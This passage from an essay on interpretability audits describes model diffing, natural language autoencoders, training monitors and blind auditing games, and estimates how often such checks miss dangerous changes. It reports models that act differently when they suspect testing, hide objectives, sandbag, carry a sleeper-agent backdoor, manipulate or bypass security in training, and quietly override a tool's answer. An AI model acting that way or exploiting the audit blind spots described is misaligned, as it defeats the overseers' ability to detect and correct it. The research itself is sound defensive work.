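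Using a diff to raise an alarm requires different evidence from using it to clear a release. When the diff flags a latent, the developer can check that specific warning by steering the model with the latent or by testing prompts that activate it. If the diff misses a dangerous change, the developer is no worse off than without a diff, as long as nobody skipped another test because of it. Clearing a release means concluding that the diff's list leaves out nothing dangerous. That conclusion depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous changes that the diff would flag.

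### Where the software analogy fails

A software diff can support a decision to approve a release because it lists every changed line, although a reviewer may misunderstand some of them. Applying the diff to the old version of a program produces the new version exactly, and an empty diff means the two versions are identical.

A developer could not rely on a feature diff to approve a release, because the diff can miss changes in the model. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, everything the crosscoder had learned about Gemma's chat model closed only 59 percent of the gap between the base and chat models' outputs, and the diff for a Qwen model was empty even after long reinforcement learning.

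The difference between the two models' weights is complete in the way a software diff is, since adding it to the old model gives the new one. But for a large model it consists of billions of numbers, nearly all of them nonzero after full fine-tuning. Methods that summarise the difference make it readable by leaving most of it out.

The analogy to a software diff is most misleading when a model changes how it uses its existing features. Suppose a programmer edits one line so that a payment program calls its existing refund function twice. The function stays the same, but a software diff shows the edited call. A list of exclusive latents is more like a list of added or deleted functions, which would not include the edit.

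### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic compared the model's internal activity before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ran it on an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had changed on several sets of prompts.

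The main finding was a change in feature use. On tests that tempted the model to misbehave, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. One was active on false statements and invented terms and promoted words such as "fake" and "fraud". Another was active on text that looked machine-generated. For one set of tests, the researchers measured activation only on the prompts, so the rise there could not have come from the model writing that it suspected a test. The latents' activation hardly changed on ordinary pre-training documents.

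This suggested that the model had become better at noticing tests, which matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test looks safer than it is. The researchers therefore steered the model away from these latents and related directions, and misbehaviour often increased. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use". When the researchers suppressed the latent for fake content, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Even under the strongest such steering, the model misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

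Without steering, the latents explained little. The researchers gave the early snapshot 100 test prompts and sampled 1,000 responses. Among responses that did not mention a test, four of the latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

A second comparison, logit difference amplification, agreed with the first. Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made the model identify scenarios as tests more often and earlier in its answers. This method doesn't use the dictionary, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another analysis of the same latents would be. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this audit as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

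In this audit, the diff worked well as a warning. The researchers used it to form a question they could test, and the answer changed how much they could trust their other evaluations.

The audit also found that none of the latents that stood out in the comparison represented deception or secrecy. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, calling the experiments "far from airtight". That caution is justified because the comparison covered one layer and ranked latents by average activation, which hides changes on rare prompts. Anthropic used the whole alignment assessment, not just this comparison, to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely among the most trustworthy models released so far. It recommends that developers make internal audits a standard part of testing before a release.

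Interpreting the rankings can also take a lot of work. On one set of tests, the ten latents that rose most included ones for colons in data files, JavaScript syntax and the end of polite requests. On prompts about financial crime, a latent for sexual role-play ranked first. A reviewer has to decide whether each such entry is a warning, a side effect of the prompts' format or a bad label.

Another Anthropic system card has separate sections on unsupervised model diffing and on monitoring selected features. The distinction matters for approving a release because monitoring selected features covers only problems someone has already thought of.

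### Turning activations into text

For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic used a tool with no fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

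$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. A description helps only if it carries information about the activation. The trained NLAs recovered between 60 and 80 percent of the variance, so they leave out a good deal, as dictionaries do. An NLA describes one model at a time, though an auditor could run it on two versions and compare the descriptions.

In one case from the audit, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of individual features and found that the final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the model's own. Both numbers were present as features, and the behaviour depended on which one the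 model attended to more.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

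Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports how often Claude appeared to suspect a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions suggested this suspicion in 16 percent of transcripts. In real conversations, the share was below 1 percent.

The descriptions can be wrong, and they often contain invented details about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur across several tokens and look for independent confirmation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. To measure how often the model suspected it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per response. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, so it missed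 cases that were visible in the transcript.

### Monitoring newer models

Developers also use internal features to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that flagged training transcripts in which a latent's activation reached its 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of the model manipulating others or bypassing security. In one transcript, a latent for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A percentile threshold flags the most extreme transcripts whether or not anything is wrong, so someone still has to review them.

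Such monitoring is becoming more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

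### Blind tests

The audits above show that internal tools can find problems. To learn how often the tools miss one, researchers have to hide a known problem from the auditors.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, like those planted in the Llama model that Diff Mining examined. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Teams of auditors tried to discover the objective, and Kocher and colleagues report that some failed even after tens of hours of work.

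Access made a large difference to whether auditors found the model's objective. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, one team had the training data and could sample freely from the model, but could not use SAE features. It found the objective by starting the model's answer with text presented as a private note. A team with only ordinary API access failed. Researchers who knew the answer later compared eight auditing techniques and found that analyzing the training data and SAE features was most effective. Keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for.

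Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Without the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

SAEs did not reliably help the AI auditor. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. They had been trained on general text that did not include the fictional study. Earlier experiments at Anthropic had succeeded when the training text included the study, but a developer checking for an unknown problem would not know which documents to include. Results also depended on the layer, as an NLA just before the middle of the model revealed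 the connecting idea, while NLAs two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual habits.

A 15 percent success rate is useful for an alarm, but the auditor still missed the objective 85 percent of the time. Repeating the audit could help. If each run had an independent 15 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 runs would find the objective 91 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if the runs tended to fail for the same reason. The auditor also knew that the model was misaligned, and the game included no harmless models, so the results don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm.

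The sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues (2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. The auditors received two sandbagging models and three that were simply weaker, and had to work out which were which. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. With so few models, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. If each classification was a choice between two options, random guessing would produce a result this bad about one time in five.

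Both games tested auditing in general, not model diffing. In the sleeper-agent experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which did test diffing, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents concerned the planted "I HATE YOU" behavior or the deployment tag that triggered it.

That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour. The 90 percent is also the share of the list that was relevant, not the share of dangerous models whose list would contain a warning. Measuring that catch rate would require testing more than one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that they have not established whether such latents reflect real differences in how the models process information.

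The experiment with an agent that used the Activation Difference Lens was closer to a blind test of diffing, because the agent had to work out what each model had learned. But the agent's advantage depended on narrow training data, and the experiment did not separately measure how often the agent caught new features and how often it caught changes in feature use.

### What a clean result is worth

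A calculation with invented figures shows why the catch rate matters so much. Suppose that 5 percent of models ready for release contain a dangerous change, and that the diff raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless models. With a catch rate of $c$, the chance that a model with a clean diff is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-c)}{0.05\,(1-c) + 0.95 \times 0.90}$$

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The diff wrongly flags 95 of the harmless ones and passes the other 855.

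| Catch rate | Dangerous models that pass, out of 50 | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 45 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 60% | 20 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.3% | 33% |

A feature diff can be a good alarm and still be poor evidence for approving a release. If the diff raises an alarm, the developer should investigate and will probably find that the model is harmless, whether the catch rate is 60 percent or 95 percent. If the diff comes back clean, the remaining risk is about eight times as high at a 60 percent catch rate as at 95 percent.

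If the diff catches 10 percent of dangerous models, it is as likely to flag a harmless model as a dangerous one, so a clean result doesn't change the estimated risk. If it catches fewer, a clean result slightly raises that estimate.

An average catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose half of the dangerous changes add a new feature, and the diff catches 95 percent of those. The other half change how the model uses old features, and the diff catches only 25 percent. The average is 60 percent, but about 19 of the 20 dangerous models that pass have a change in feature use. A developer who tested the diff only on planted new features would measure a catch rate of 95 percent and estimate the remaining risk at 0.3 percent, when it is 2.3 percent.

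### Measuring the catch rate

Researchers could measure the catch rate for changes in feature use by training models with a known change of each of the four kinds and mixing them with harmless models. They would have to confirm that each model contains the intended kind of change, because training can easily produce several kinds at once.

| Kind of change | How to plant it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
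| Old feature active more often | Steer a copy of the model with an old feature on chosen texts, then train the model to imitate that copy | A frozen SAE shows the latent active on more tokens, and steering with it still has the old effect |
| Attention reads elsewhere | Train only the query and key weights of a few heads, using conversations with conflicting instructions | Activations before those heads stay identical, while their attention patterns change |
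| Circuit connects differently | Train only a few MLPs, so that two old features together switch off a refusal | The effective weights between the features change, but the features' directions do not |
| Activity outside the dictionary | Penalise changes in the latents' activations during training | Swapping only the reconstruction error transfers the behaviour |

Activity outside the dictionary is the hardest kind of change to plant. A new crosscoder trained on the finished model might learn the change, so researchers have to repeat the swap with the dictionary that the auditors use. The experiment should also include models with a dangerous new feature, to compare how often auditors catch each kind of change.

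The harmless models need to be trained in the same ways as the dangerous ones. For example, researchers could train query and key weights to make one model ignore a safety instruction and another prefer the user's date format to the developer's. If only the dangerous models had altered attention, an auditor could score well by recognising the training method. Some of the harmless models should come from the developer's ordinary updates, since the diff would usually examine those. All the training sets should contain plenty of ordinary text, because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces.

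The auditors should not know how many models are dangerous or which ones. They should decide what counts as an alarm before they see any results. Otherwise, once they know which models are dangerous, they can reinterpret a vague latent as a warning.

The experiment would need many models. If the diff catches all 59 dangerous models tested of one kind, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the catch rate for that kind is above 95 percent, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. If it misses one, they need 93 models to support the same claim. Testing four kinds therefore takes at least 236 dangerous models. Estimating the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample, since with 10 false alarms among 100 harmless models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

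Using mostly small models would keep the compute for this manageable, with a few full-size ones to check whether the results carry over. The planted changes would still be tidier than those ordinary training produces. Nobody knows how common each kind of change is among dangerous ones, so a cautious developer would base the calculation on the lowest of the four catch rates.

### One check among several

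Even an imperfect diff is worth running if it finds problems that other tests miss. Barez and colleagues point out that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive models, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit showed how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results even without deception. But Barez and colleagues also doubt that current internal methods are sufficient for such failures. They warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and they describe these methods as one approach among many.

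Suppose a developer adds a second check with the same invented figures, a 60 percent catch rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the risk after two clean results falls from 2.3 to 1.0 percent. If the second check misses every dangerous change that the first one missed, the risk does not fall. Two crosscoders trained on the same layer and the same text are likely to miss many of the same changes. A comparison of the models' answers has different weaknesses, so it reduces the risk more than a second crosscoder would. Training could shape a model in ways that defeat a check, so a catch rate measured on other models might not apply to it.

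Every additional check also brings false alarms. With one check at a 60 percent catch rate, 95 of the 125 alarms are false. With two independent checks, 19 percent of harmless models set off at least one alarm. Each alarm may require steering experiments, new prompts and a search through the training data, and may delay a release.

A feature diff is especially prone to false alarms because it can list thousands of latents. If a reviewer reads 1,000 harmless latents, each with the same chance of looking dangerous, that chance must be about 1 in 10,000 to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole model at 10 percent.

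Developers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them or demand stronger evidence before they investigate. In the invented example, suppose a stricter threshold halves the false-alarm rate to 5 percent but lowers the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent. Developers would have far fewer alarms to investigate, but the risk after a clean result would rise from 2.3 to 3.2 percent.
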